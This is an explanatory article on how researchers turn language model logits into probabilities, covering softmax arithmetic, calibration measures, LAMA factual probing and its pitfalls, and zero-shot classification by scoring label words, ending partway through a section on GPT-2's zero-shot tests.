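# Reading a language model's beliefs from its logits

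## From logits to a probability for each answer

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes a score, called a logit, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the next one. These scores hold more information than the single word the model goes on to print. A researcher can compare the scores of a few chosen words, such as "Florence" and "Rome" after a sentence about Dante's birthplace, or "positive" and "negative" after a film review. Researchers have used such comparisons, which all rely on the same arithmetic, to find out which facts a model has stored, to classify texts without training a separate classifier, and to estimate how strongly a model favours a claim. This last estimate resembles what philosophers call a credence, a degree of belief in a proposition, but researchers disagree about whether comparing scores can provide one.

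### Tokens, logits and the softmax

Language models process text as tokens, which are strings from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer words are split into several. *On Discriminative vs. Generative classifiers* (Pang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "take pancake from pan", which the Llama 3 tokenizer splits into five tokens, including "panc" and "ake".

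The network passes the tokens through a stack of layers and produces a list of numbers, called the final hidden vector, for each position in the text. A table of learned numbers, the output matrix, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies that token's row by the hidden vector, number by number, and adds up the products. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, write the full calculation as softmax(Wh + b), where h is the hidden vector, W is the output matrix and b is a fixed offset for each token, which some models omit. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes a model with a hidden vector of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its output matrix therefore has about 38.6 million entries, and the model computes 50,257 logits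 for every prediction.

A logit can be any number, including a negative one. The softmax function turns the full set of logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that are positive and sum to one:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of this fraction by exp(c), so the probabilities don't change. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a logit of 12 means nothing by itself. For two tokens a and b at the same position, zₐ − z_b equals the logarithm of p(a)/p(b), the log-odds of a against b.

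All 50,257 logits in the example are computed from the same 768 numbers, so they cannot vary independently, and the model cannot produce some probability distributions over the vocabulary. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes this limit, known as the softmax bottleneck, as a partial obstacle in practice. It affects comparisons between words, because a change in the context that raises one word's score tends to raise the scores of words with similar rows in the output matrix.

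### Two answers and everything else

Suppose a model has processed a film review followed by "The verdict of this review is". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that its vocabulary has only three tokens. Two of them are label words, which a researcher has chosen to stand for the classes.

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Token probability | Share between the labels | Share at temperature 2 |
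|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| negative | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| very | 4.0 | 54.60 | 0.84 | – | – |

Each token's probability is its exponential divided by the sum of all the exponentials, 64.71. The most likely continuation is "very", which could lead to either verdict. To get an answer to the question, the researcher drops "very" and rescales the other two probabilities so that they sum to one. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) states the general rule, which is to divide each label's probability by the total probability of all the labels. Here that total, called the label mass, is 0.16, and the resulting probabilities, 0.73 and 0.27, are the restricted distribution.

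Rescaling does not change the log-odds, which remain 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, so "positive" is still about 2.7 times as probable as "negative". However, the rescaled probabilities do not show the label mass. If "very" had a logit of −4, the two labels would hold 99.8% of the probability; with a logit of 10, they would hold less than 0.05%. The rescaled probabilities would be 0.73 and 0.27 in both cases. They also do not show what kind of word received the remaining probability. "Favourable" would be further evidence for the positive class, "mixed" would be evidence against both classes, and a line break would not be evidence about the review. Readers cannot tell these cases apart from the 0.73 alone, so it is good practice to report the label mass next to it.

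A better prompt can raise the label mass. In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) first consider comparing the probabilities of a happy and a sad emoticon as the next token after a review. But words that open a new sentence, such as "The", are far more likely than either emoticon. Adding "This movie is" to the end of the review moves probability towards adjectives that indicate sentiment, like "good" and "boring".

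Another remedy is to count more than one word per class. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for tracing a model's classifications back to features of the input, looks among the most probable tokens, adds up the probabilities of all those that express the same class, and then rescales the totals across the classes. This recovers probability that a single label word misses. The paper calls the result a calibrated probability, which overstates it, because rescaling makes the numbers sum to one but doesn't ensure that they match real-world frequencies. Labels that span several tokens need a further step, since their score combines the log-probabilities of all their tokens.

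The last column of the table shows the effect of temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax is applied. At temperature 2 the logits become 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0. The log-odds halve, the share of "positive" falls from 0.73 to 0.62, and the label mass rises from 0.16 to 0.37 because "very" loses some of its lead. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution instead. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) points out that no positive temperature changes the order of the tokens, so the top choice stays the same while its probability can move almost anywhere between an even split and certainty. The order of classes can change, however, when a class includes several tokens. If one class has two tokens at 0.3 each and another has a single token at 0.4, the first class leads at temperature 1 but loses at a low enough temperature. Any probability read from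 a model therefore depends on the temperature, which is normally 1, the value that leaves the logits unchanged.

Mattei and Loureiro also show that log-probabilities work as well as logits for these calculations. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that all tokens share, and that constant cancels. This matters because commercial services rarely provide raw logits. Many do not provide log-probabilities either, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) note in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, so outside researchers have to work from generated text.

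### Two meanings of "generative classification"

Comparing label words in this way is called generative classification, because the model generates text. Pang and colleagues use the term for models that write out the name of an action seen in a video. They found that such models confuse actions whose names share tokens, like "add onion" and "add rice". If each action gets a single new token, the method becomes equivalent to an ordinary classifier with one output per class.

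In the term's older, statistical meaning, a generative classifier models the text given the label. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, put each candidate label in front of the text and choose the label that makes the text most probable. This takes one run of the model per label. They also test a variant with the label at the end, which needs only one run, and they call it "pseudo-generative" because it no longer models the text given the label. Most work on language models uses "direct scoring" for scoring the label after the text and "channel scoring" for scoring the text after the label. Bayes' rule connects the two, since P(label | text) is proportional to P(text | label) × P(label). If a model's probabilities were perfectly consistent, both methods would give the same answer once the label's prior probability was included, but with real models the answers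 may differ.

### What training fits

Most current language models work from left to right, predicting each token from the tokens before it. Masked models, the best known of which is Google's BERT (2018), fill a gap using the text on both sides. Both types can complete cloze prompts, which are sentences with a missing word. In "Dante was born in ___ in the year 1265", an example from Petroni and colleagues, a masked model can use the year as a clue. A left-to-right model must predict the birthplace before the year appears, so a researcher has to rewrite the sentence with the gap at the end.

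Training adjusts the network to lower its cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the training text continues "The food was" with "delicious" 70% of the time and "bland" 30% of the time. A model that gives "delicious" a probability of 0.9 and "bland" 0.1 has an average loss of 0.76 (using natural logarithms), and one that gives each 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. The loss reaches its minimum, 0.61, when the probability of "delicious" is 0.7. Saunshi and colleagues show that, in general, only the true distribution of next words minimises the expected cross-entropy. They add that a model with a short hidden vector is guaranteed to match this distribution only in part. At the optimum, the average of the word vectors weighted by the model's probabilities equals the average weighted by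 the true ones, but the individual probabilities may still differ.

The 70% in the example describes sentences, and it may differ from the share of meals that tasted good because people may write more often about good meals. Different writers also believe different things. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) formalizes this by treating the target of training as a weighted sum over possible speakers, each with their own picture of the world. One speaker might be the Viking hero Ragnar Loðbrók and another a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. Even a perfect model of text would give a sentence a probability that depends on both how many writers believe it and how readily they write it down.

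A model that has had only this training is a base model. Companies seldom offer base models to the public. They train them further to follow instructions, to please human raters and, increasingly, to solve problems that a program can check. The result is a post-trained model. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) explains how these extra steps change the training target. Training on example answers still uses cross-entropy, but the text is now a selection of helpful responses instead of a broad sample of writing. Training on rewards changes the target more, because each answer gets its own reward and the expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the best-scoring answer. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model near its earlier distribution, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. After training on rewards, we can no longer read the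 token probabilities as estimates of how often people write something.

### Calibration

Testing a set of probabilities requires outcomes. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its predictions are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions, so no single answer can confirm or refute it.

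The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives an example with nine predictions in five bins. The top bin, from 0.8 to 1, holds three predictions, with confidences of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.83. Their average is 0.87, but only two of the three are correct, so the gap is 0.20. The bin holds a third of the predictions, so it adds 0.067 to the ECE. The other bins bring the total to 0.104.

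That figure depends heavily on the bins. With ten bins instead of five, the same nine predictions give about 0.18, if a confidence of exactly 0.70 goes in the bin that ends there. Errors can also cancel inside a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns. If half the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.65 and are right 75% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.75 and are right 65% of the time, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, and the bin's measured error is zero.

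A model can have a low ECE even if its answers carry almost no information. In Pavlovic's example, seven of ten pictures show cats, and a model that answers "cat" every time with a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero. Many researchers therefore add the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The three predictions in the top bin above score 0.85, 0.02 and 0.03, or 0.30 on average. Because of the one confident mistake, this is worse than the 0.25 that saying 0.5 each time would have scored, even though the other two answers were good.

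*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) splits the expected Brier score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty

The uncertainty term depends only on the data. Refinement measures how well the predictions separate the cases that come true from those that do not. The cat model has no calibration error and no refinement, so its score of 0.21 comes entirely from the uncertainty term (0.7 × 0.3).

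ECE also depends on which probabilities are included. Guo and colleagues count only the top answer to each question. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) counts all four options of a multiple-choice question as separate predictions. Under this second method, a model that gives every option 0.25 has an ECE of zero, because a quarter of the options are correct. ECE values from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

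Cross-entropy training doesn't always produce calibrated probabilities, even though its ideal solution is the true distribution. Guo and colleagues found this in image classifiers. Late in the training of one large network, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on those images got worse, which means the probabilities worsened even as more of the top answers were correct. Their remedy, temperature scaling, fits a single temperature on a held-out set of labelled examples. It can correct general overconfidence, but it cannot change which answer ranks first. It also needs enough examples. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the model happens to get every held-out example right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which gives the top answer a probability of 1 every time.

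### The next word, the right answer and the event

Calibration is always relative to a target, and people who read probabilities off a language model have had different targets in mind. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with a model that has to put a probability on the word "heads" for a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the correct probability for the token "heads" depends on what the model is meant to do. If it is meant to predict text, the correct probability is the share of writers who would put "heads" at that point. This could well be above 0.6, since models generally give "heads" more than half the probability even when the prompt says the coin is fair. If the model is meant to give the right answer as often as possible, it should always say "heads", so the correct probability is 1, even though the answer will be right in only 60%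 of tosses. If it is meant to report how likely heads is, the correct probability is 0.6. A measured probability of 0.85 would therefore be too low for a model meant to be right as often as possible, and too high for one meant to report the odds.

Each target needs its own test. We test a model as a predictor of text by comparing its token probabilities with the tokens that follow in text it has not seen. Mattei and Loureiro call agreement between the two "next-token calibration". They distinguish it from "semantic calibration", which concerns answers to questions and requires that answers given with 70% confidence be right 70% of the time. A model can pass this second test on thousands of quiz questions with settled answers without having to estimate the probability of a chance event. Testing its estimate for the coin requires many tosses, or a known bias, for comparison. Wagner and Abend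 would rather have the model write "60%" in its answer than use the probability of the word "heads". Their proposal depends on what one thinks a token probability can mean.

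## The LAMA test: ranking missing words to find stored facts

A knowledge base stores facts in a fixed format, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), so that a program can look them up. To build one from text, engineers need a series of programs that find the names in a sentence, work out which person or place each name refers to, and identify the relation between them, and errors accumulate at each step. In 2019, Petroni and colleagues tested whether a language model could supply such facts directly. They gave models sentences with a missing word and checked whether the most probable word was the right one. They named the test LAMA, for LAnguage Model Analysis, and later researchers adopted the phrase "language models as knowledge bases" from the paper's title.

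"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" uses the working definition that a model knows a fact if it can correctly fill the gap in a sentence that expresses it. This makes knowledge easy to measure, but a model can fill a gap correctly for several reasons, and much of the later research tried to tell them apart.

### How the test works

Every fact has a subject, a relation and an object. For each relation, the researchers wrote one cloze prompt by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]" for place of birth. To test a fact, they filled in the subject, left the object blank and ranked the candidate words by the probability the model gave each one.

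The object has to be a single token, because scoring longer answers involves further choices that would affect the results, such as how to adjust for length. The researchers limited all six models to the roughly 21,000 tokens that their vocabularies share, because ranking the right answer first is harder in a longer list. BERT's full vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, while ELMo's has about 800,000.

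The main score is precision at one, the percentage of facts for which the right object ranks first. Some relations, such as "shares a border with", allow several right objects, so before ranking, the researchers removed all the known right objects except the one being tested. They averaged the scores within each relation and then across relations.

The facts came from four sources. Google-RE provided places of birth, dates of birth and places of death that people had extracted from Wikipedia. T-REx, the largest source, provided up to 1,000 facts from the Wikidata knowledge base for each of 41 relations. ConceptNet provided common-sense facts, such as what birds have or what a pond is for. SQuAD provided questions about Wikipedia articles, and the researchers reworded 305 of them as sentences with a gap.

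"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" compares the language models with three other methods. The first always guesses the objects that occur most often for a relation in the test data, so its score is the best a model could get while ignoring the subject. The second is a relation extraction program, which received the Wikipedia sentences that state the test facts. Its stronger version had an "oracle" for linking names, which gave the program credit for the right answer if it found any fact of the right type in a sentence, even if it had picked out the wrong names. The third, DrQA, searches Wikipedia and extracts an answer from the articles it finds.

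| Source | Facts | Frequent objects | Specialised system | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 4.4% | 7.6% (extraction with oracle) | 10.5% |
| T-REx, all | 34,039 | 22.0% | 33.8% (extraction with oracle) | 32.3% |
| T-REx, one-to-one | 937 | 1.8% | 10.0% (extraction with oracle) | 74.5% |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 20,006 | 23.9% | 33.8% (extraction with oracle) | 34.2% |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 13,096 | 22.0% | 36.7% (extraction with oracle) | 24.3% |
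| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8% | – | 19.2% |
| SQuAD | 305 | – | 37.5% (DrQA) | 17.4% |

BERT-large, the best of the six models overall, nearly matched the extraction program's average score on T-REx without being trained for the task. But its accuracy varied widely across relations. The 74.5% covers only two relations, including "capital of". On many-to-many relations, BERT-large did only about two points better than guessing frequent objects.

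The ranking contains more information than the top answer alone. On T-REx, BERT-large ranked the correct object in its top ten words about 60% of the time, and in its top hundred about 80% of the time. The log-probability of its top answer also correlated strongly with being correct, although this doesn't show that its probabilities were calibrated.

BERT-large also did better when the object appeared often in its training text, but not when the subject did. This is harder to reconcile with looking up facts, because we might expect the opposite if the model were retrieving facts about the subject. Petroni and colleagues warned that the model might have learned which words tend to occur together.

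### What the printed probabilities mean

The paper lists log-probabilities for a sample of BERT-large's answers, which we can convert to probabilities by exponentiating. After "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in", Rome and Florence both have a log-probability of −1.8, or a probability of about 0.17. Naples has 0.15, Milan 0.09 and Bologna 0.08. Florence is correct, but Rome is listed first, so the answer counts as a miss.

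At the printed precision, the log-odds between Rome and Florence are zero, so it would be odd to say that the model believes Conti was born in Rome. If believing a claim means giving it more than half the probability, the model has no belief about which city Conti was born in. But it gives the five Italian cities a combined probability of about 0.65, so it could count as believing that Conti was born in Italy. Precision at one measures only whether the top-ranked word is correct, not how the probability is spread across the cities.

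After "Adolphe Adam died in", Paris has a log-probability of −0.5, or a probability of 0.61. London is second with a probability of 0.03, so Paris is about 20 times as probable (log-odds of 3.0). On either reading, "the model believes he died in Paris" fits these results. But the numbers could come from a stored fact about this composer or from a general expectation that people with French names die in Paris. We would need other prompts to find out which.

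A low probability can also reflect the wording of the sentence. "The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in" could continue with a place or a date, and BERT-large's top four words are Manila, Philippines, February and December, none above 0.05. After "English bulldog is a subclass of", the model gives "dogs" 0.74 and "dog" 0.09, which counts as an error because the expected answer is "dog". Different forms of one answer split the probability between them, as synonyms do.

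### Better prompts recover more facts

Petroni and colleagues found that other wordings gave better scores for some relations and worse scores for others. They argued that LAMA therefore measures a lower bound on what a model knows. They pointed out that an ordinary knowledge base has the same limitation. If it stores a relation as "works-for", a user who asks for "is-working-for" gets nothing, even though the fact is there.

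Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tried to raise this bound. They found Wikipedia sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact, and turned the words connecting the two into new prompts. They also paraphrased prompts by translating them into German and back. They then chose the best prompts using a separate set of facts. With one prompt per relation, BERT-large's score on T-REx rose from 32.3% to 39.4%, and with a weighted combination of prompts it reached 43.9%.

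Some of the gains were large. For a person's religion, "who converted to" did 60 percentage points better than "is affiliated with the … religion". Changing "plays in" to "plays at" in the prompt for a player's position added 23 points. After "DirectX is developed by", BERT gives Intel a probability of 0.35 and Microsoft 0.11, but with "___ released the DirectX", Microsoft comes first with 0.17. Anyone using only the first prompt would conclude that the model had the fact wrong.

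If a fact counts as known when the model gets it right with any of the prompts, BERT-large scores 56.1%. This figure is hard to interpret because dozens of prompts also give the model dozens of chances to guess correctly. Jiang and colleagues knew that guessing could inflate the results, since more than half of the right answers for native language are "French". They therefore also computed accuracy separately for each object and then averaged, which cut the score for guessing the most common object from 22.0% to 2.2%. On this stricter measure, their prompts still raised BERT-large's score from 25.7% to 30.7%.

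### Guessing from names and common answers

LAMA scores can be too high as well as too low. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) compares BERT to a quiz contestant who correctly says that the actor Jean Marais spoke French, but then says that Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, spoke Italian. The contestant seems to be guessing from the names, so the correct answer may not reflect a stored fact.

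To measure this effect, they removed questions whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as who produces the Apple Watch. For facts about people, they also asked BERT which language, city or country each part of the name suggested, and removed the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three answers. On Google-RE and T-REx combined, BERT-base's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2% and BERT-large's from 30.6% to 23.0%.

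BERT's lower score on the remaining questions is better explained by the loss of helpful names than by those questions being harder. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT-base that received a vector computed from Wikipedia's text and links for each person or thing instead of the name. Filtering the questions hardly changed its score, from 29.1% to 28.2%. Their filter covers places of death, and it would remove the question about Adolphe Adam if BERT associated either "Adolphe" or "Adam" with Paris.

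A model can also raise its LAMA score by giving common answers. In LAMA, the five most frequent objects of a relation account for 48% of its facts on average. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a second test, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations but with every object of a relation appearing equally often. The five most frequent objects now accounted for only 8% of the facts, yet BERT-large's five most frequent answers still made up 52% of its predictions. Its precision fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

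Cao and colleagues then hid the subject as well, so that the prompt read "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, the model's answers with and without the subject had a correlation above 0.6. They concluded that the prompt largely determines the answers and that the subject has only a moderate influence. Contextual calibration, a correction for classifiers, also runs a prompt with its content removed.

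That influence is still substantial. Always giving the most common answer in WIKI-UNI would be right 1.7% of the time, so BERT-large could not have reached 16.5% without using the subject. The experiment does not show how much of this accuracy came from stored facts and how much from clues in the subjects' names.

### Prompts that learn the answers

Prompt search makes guessing harder to rule out, because the search itself uses known facts. Cao and colleagues found that, among prompts earlier researchers had mined from Wikipedia, "was born in" scored 40.3% at predicting where someone worked, while "used to work in" scored 11.0%. The first prompt is about birthplace, but the cities it tends to produce are close to the most common workplaces in LAMA.

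Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* studied this problem with a prompt method called OptiPrompt, which replaces the words of a prompt with vectors and adjusts them on training facts while the model stays fixed. It raised BERT-base's score on T-REx from 31.1% to 48.6%. They then applied it to a network with BERT's structure but random parameters, which cannot contain any facts, and still got some right answers. A simple classifier that only counted which words in a subject's name went with which object scored 24.6%. It had learned, for example, that organisations with "football" in their name usually belong to FIFA.

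They used such controls to split the test into "easy" and "hard" facts. A fact is easy if the simple classifier or either of two partly or fully randomised versions of BERT could predict it after training on other facts, and the rest are hard. The comparison includes AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that searches for a string of tokens that works well as a prompt.

| Prompt for BERT-base | Hard (23,493) | Easy (10,546) | All facts |
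|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 24.3% | 41.5% | 31.1% |
| Mined or paraphrased | 25.6% | 47.0% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 26.7% | 68.2% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 33.0% | 75.6% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt's advantage over hand-written prompts comes mostly from the easy facts and shrinks to 2.4 points on the hard ones. Its prompt for the position a person held produced "bishop" every time. OptiPrompt still leads hand-written prompts by 8.7 points on the hard facts, so it probably recovers some facts that they miss. Zhong and colleagues caution that a better classifier might predict some of the hard facts too.

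The lower-bound argument therefore works best for prompts that researchers write without using known answers. If they fit a prompt to known facts, the prompt can add information of its own, and the score may exceed what the model has stored. Even with a hand-written prompt, some right answers are lucky guesses. So the score is a lower bound on the facts a model can complete, but not necessarily on the facts it has stored.

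### Negation, distraction and paraphrase

A person who believes that birds can fly will also deny that birds cannot fly, and hearing the word "talk" first will not change their mind. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) tested whether language models are this consistent. For one test, they added "not" to LAMA's prompts. On many-to-one relations in T-REx, BERT-large gave the same top answer with and without "not" for 45% of the facts, and one version of ELMo did so for 89%.

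BERT-large gives "fly" a probability of 0.61 after "Birds can" and 0.74 after "Birds cannot". These numbers are incoherent as degrees of belief in the two finished sentences, because the probabilities of a claim and its denial should add up to one. They can still both be reasonable predictions of text, since each is an estimate of how often "fly" follows its opening, and sentences that begin "Birds cannot" may well be about flying. The negation test is therefore stronger evidence against reading the numbers as beliefs than against BERT's ability to predict text.

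For the distraction test, the researchers put a wrong answer and a question mark before the prompt. After "Talk? Birds can", BERT-large gives "talk" 0.82 and "fly" 0.08. The extra word reversed the odds, which had been about ten to one in favour of "fly". They ran this test only on questions BERT-large had answered correctly. On many-to-one relations, its accuracy fell from 100% to 40% when the extra word was one of its leading wrong answers, and to 78% when the word was random.

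Kassner and Schütze also looked for a probability above which answers could be trusted, but found none that worked across prompts. BERT-large gives "Plato" a probability of 0.22 after "Platonism is named after" and 0.79 after "Platonism is not named after". LAMA has no option to decline to answer, so even very weak guesses count as answers. For "Hamburg Airport is named after", the top word has a probability below 0.001.

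Rewording a prompt is a gentler test, because the right answer stays the same. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) collected 328 prompts for 38 relations and had experts check that they were paraphrases. For instance, "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" should lead to the same television channel. The model could choose only among the relation's objects, which makes the task easier than LAMA. BERT-large got 48.1% right with the original prompts.

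Two paraphrases produced the same answer only 61.1% of the time. BERT-large was right under every wording for 29.5% of the facts, and under at least one wording for 65.7%. The stricter figure is closer to what we expect of a belief, since beliefs shouldn't depend on phrasing. But consistency alone is not evidence of knowledge, because a model that always gave the most common object would be perfectly consistent and right 23.1% of the time.

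### Factual probing since 2024

Researchers still use LAMA as a quick check on stored facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models meant to rely on supplied documents instead of memory. It reports that one model scored 34.7% on LAMA after training on ordinary text and 3.9% after training on anonymised text. The drop confirms that the score depends on what a model has read about particular people and things. But the comparison can't separate stored facts from guesses based on names, because anonymising the text weakens both.

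The test's format has become dated. As *REAP* (2026) notes, LAMA assumes that every question has exactly one answer, whereas newer competitions in building knowledge bases from models allow none, one or many. LAMA also relies on single-token answers and gaps in the middle of a sentence, which suit masked models like BERT better than the left-to-right models that have largely replaced them. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) solves these last two problems by writing out a full statement for each candidate answer and ranking the statements by the sum of their tokens' log-probabilities.

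*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) used this method to test whether the resulting probabilities are calibrated. The researchers applied a softmax to the totals to get a restricted distribution over the candidates, and tested 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters. They measured calibration with a variant of expected calibration error in which every bin holds the same number of predictions. BERT-large was right 19.3% of the time, with an error of 0.452. A post-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters was right 62.2% of the time, with an error of 0.086. Nearly all the models were overconfident, and the masked models were worse than left-to-right models of similar accuracy. The researchers suspect this is because masked models never learn to assign a probability to a whole sentence, so the total for a statement is only a substitute for that probability.

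Using several wordings greatly reduced the error. The best method was to run five paraphrases, add up the probabilities from those that gave the chosen answer, and divide by five. If three paraphrases give the chosen answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the other two give something else, the confidence is 0.48. This method reduced the error to 0.198 for BERT-large and 0.048 for the Llama model. The inconsistency that Elazar and colleagues had found can therefore help in judging how far to trust an answer.

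These figures also depend on the scoring rule and the number of candidate answers. When Kissling and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of a statement's tokens instead of adding them, one model's confidence never went above 0.5. Smaller left-to-right models looked better calibrated when there were more candidates. An error of 0.048 therefore applies to a model with a particular list of answers and scoring rule, and it may not carry over to open questions.

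Other researchers doubt that output probabilities capture everything a model has stored. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures knowledge of a fact as the share of all pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right one scores higher. It compares scores based on token probabilities with scores from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Across three models and about 1,700 questions, the probe's result was on average 40% higher than the best result from token probabilities, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

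Their example is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. Gemma gives "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Its token probabilities put only three of eight pairs in the right order, while the probe gets all eight right.

The example is less convincing than the average, because the answer is in the question. Always preferring a company named in the question would also get all eight pairs right, and Poerner and colleagues' name filter removed 81% of LAMA's manufacturer questions for this reason. But Gekhman and colleagues also found the gap in all three models for spouses, record labels and authors, where the question rarely contains the full answer.

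## Zero-shot classification by comparing label words

LAMA ranks candidate words to see which city or employer a model connects with a person. The same ranking can classify texts if the candidates are category names. Researchers call this zero-shot classification when the model gets no labelled examples of the task. An ordinary classifier learns from hundreds or thousands of labelled texts, but here only the wording of the prompt and the category names guide the model.

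A researcher writes a prompt that turns the text into a sentence with a gap and picks a label word for each class. The model scores each label word at the gap, and the predicted class is the one whose word scores highest. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, call the prompt template a pattern and the choice of label words a verbalizer. They apply the softmax to the logits of the label words alone, which gives the restricted distribution.

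For restaurant reviews with one to five stars, one of their patterns adds "All in all, it was ___" after the review, and the label words are "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great". To test whether two sentences contradict each other, they write "Mia likes pie? ___, Mia hates pie" and compare "Yes" with "No". The label word is the only definition of its class that the model gets, so the results depend, for example, on how well "okay" describes a three-star meal.

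### Labels of several tokens

Schick and Schütze used one word per class, but many class names are longer. The log-probability of a label y with m tokens is the sum

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

To score a label, the researcher appends it to the prompt, runs the model once and adds up the log-probabilities of the label's tokens. Biderman and colleagues explain that each label may need its own run, but a single-token label needs no extra run because any run on the same prompt already gives its score.

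No token has a log-probability above zero, so each extra token can only lower the sum. Suppose a model has to sort a news article into one of three classes, with these invented probabilities:

| Label | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Per token | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.10 | **−2.30** | −2.30 | −0.38 |
| Sci/Tech | 0.02, 0.50, 0.90 | −4.71 | **−1.57** | −0.59 |
| Entertainment | 0.08 | −2.53 | −2.53 | **−0.19** |

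Each scoring rule produces a different winner (in bold). The plain sum gives the probability that the model writes exactly this label next, and it is highest for "Sports". Dividing by the number of tokens favours "Sci/Tech" because "/" and "Tech" are easy to predict after "Sci", which has more to do with the label's spelling than with the article. Dividing by the number of characters makes the score independent of how the tokenizer splits words, but it favours "Entertainment" because the word is long. No rule removes the effect of length without assuming how length should count.

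A length-normalised score is also not the probability of the label. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces a model's knowledge back to its training data, measures how strongly a model favours an answer by the exponential of the average log-probability. This score would be 0.21 for "Sci/Tech", although the model's probability of writing that label is only 0.009.

Researchers can avoid the length problem by listing the options in the prompt and using the letters A to D as labels, but this works only if the model can connect letters with answers. Biderman and colleagues compared the two methods on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that nearly all have four options. Mistral-7B got 50.1% right when the researchers scored the answers' text and 72.4% when they scored the letters. For Falcon-7B, switching to letters lowered accuracy from 40.2% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing. Someone who scored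 only the letters might conclude that Falcon knew none of the answers, even though it did better than guessing when the text was scored.

### GPT-2's zero-shot tests

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, tested how well a language model could perform tasks without task-specific training. They used OpenAI's GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. These pages contain natural demonstrations of many tasks, such as a French phrase followed by its English translation. The researchers suspected that a large enough model would learn to perform these tasks because doing so helps it predict the text.

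OpenAI ran some of its tests of GPT-2 by comparing candidate answers. The Children's Book Test removes a word from a sentence and offers ten choices. OpenAI put each choice in the gap and computed the probability of that word together with the rest of the sentence. When the missing word was a common noun, GPT-2 picked the right one 93.3% of the time. It scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 puzzles about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. OpenAI gives the previous record as 63.7% and human accuracy as above 92%.

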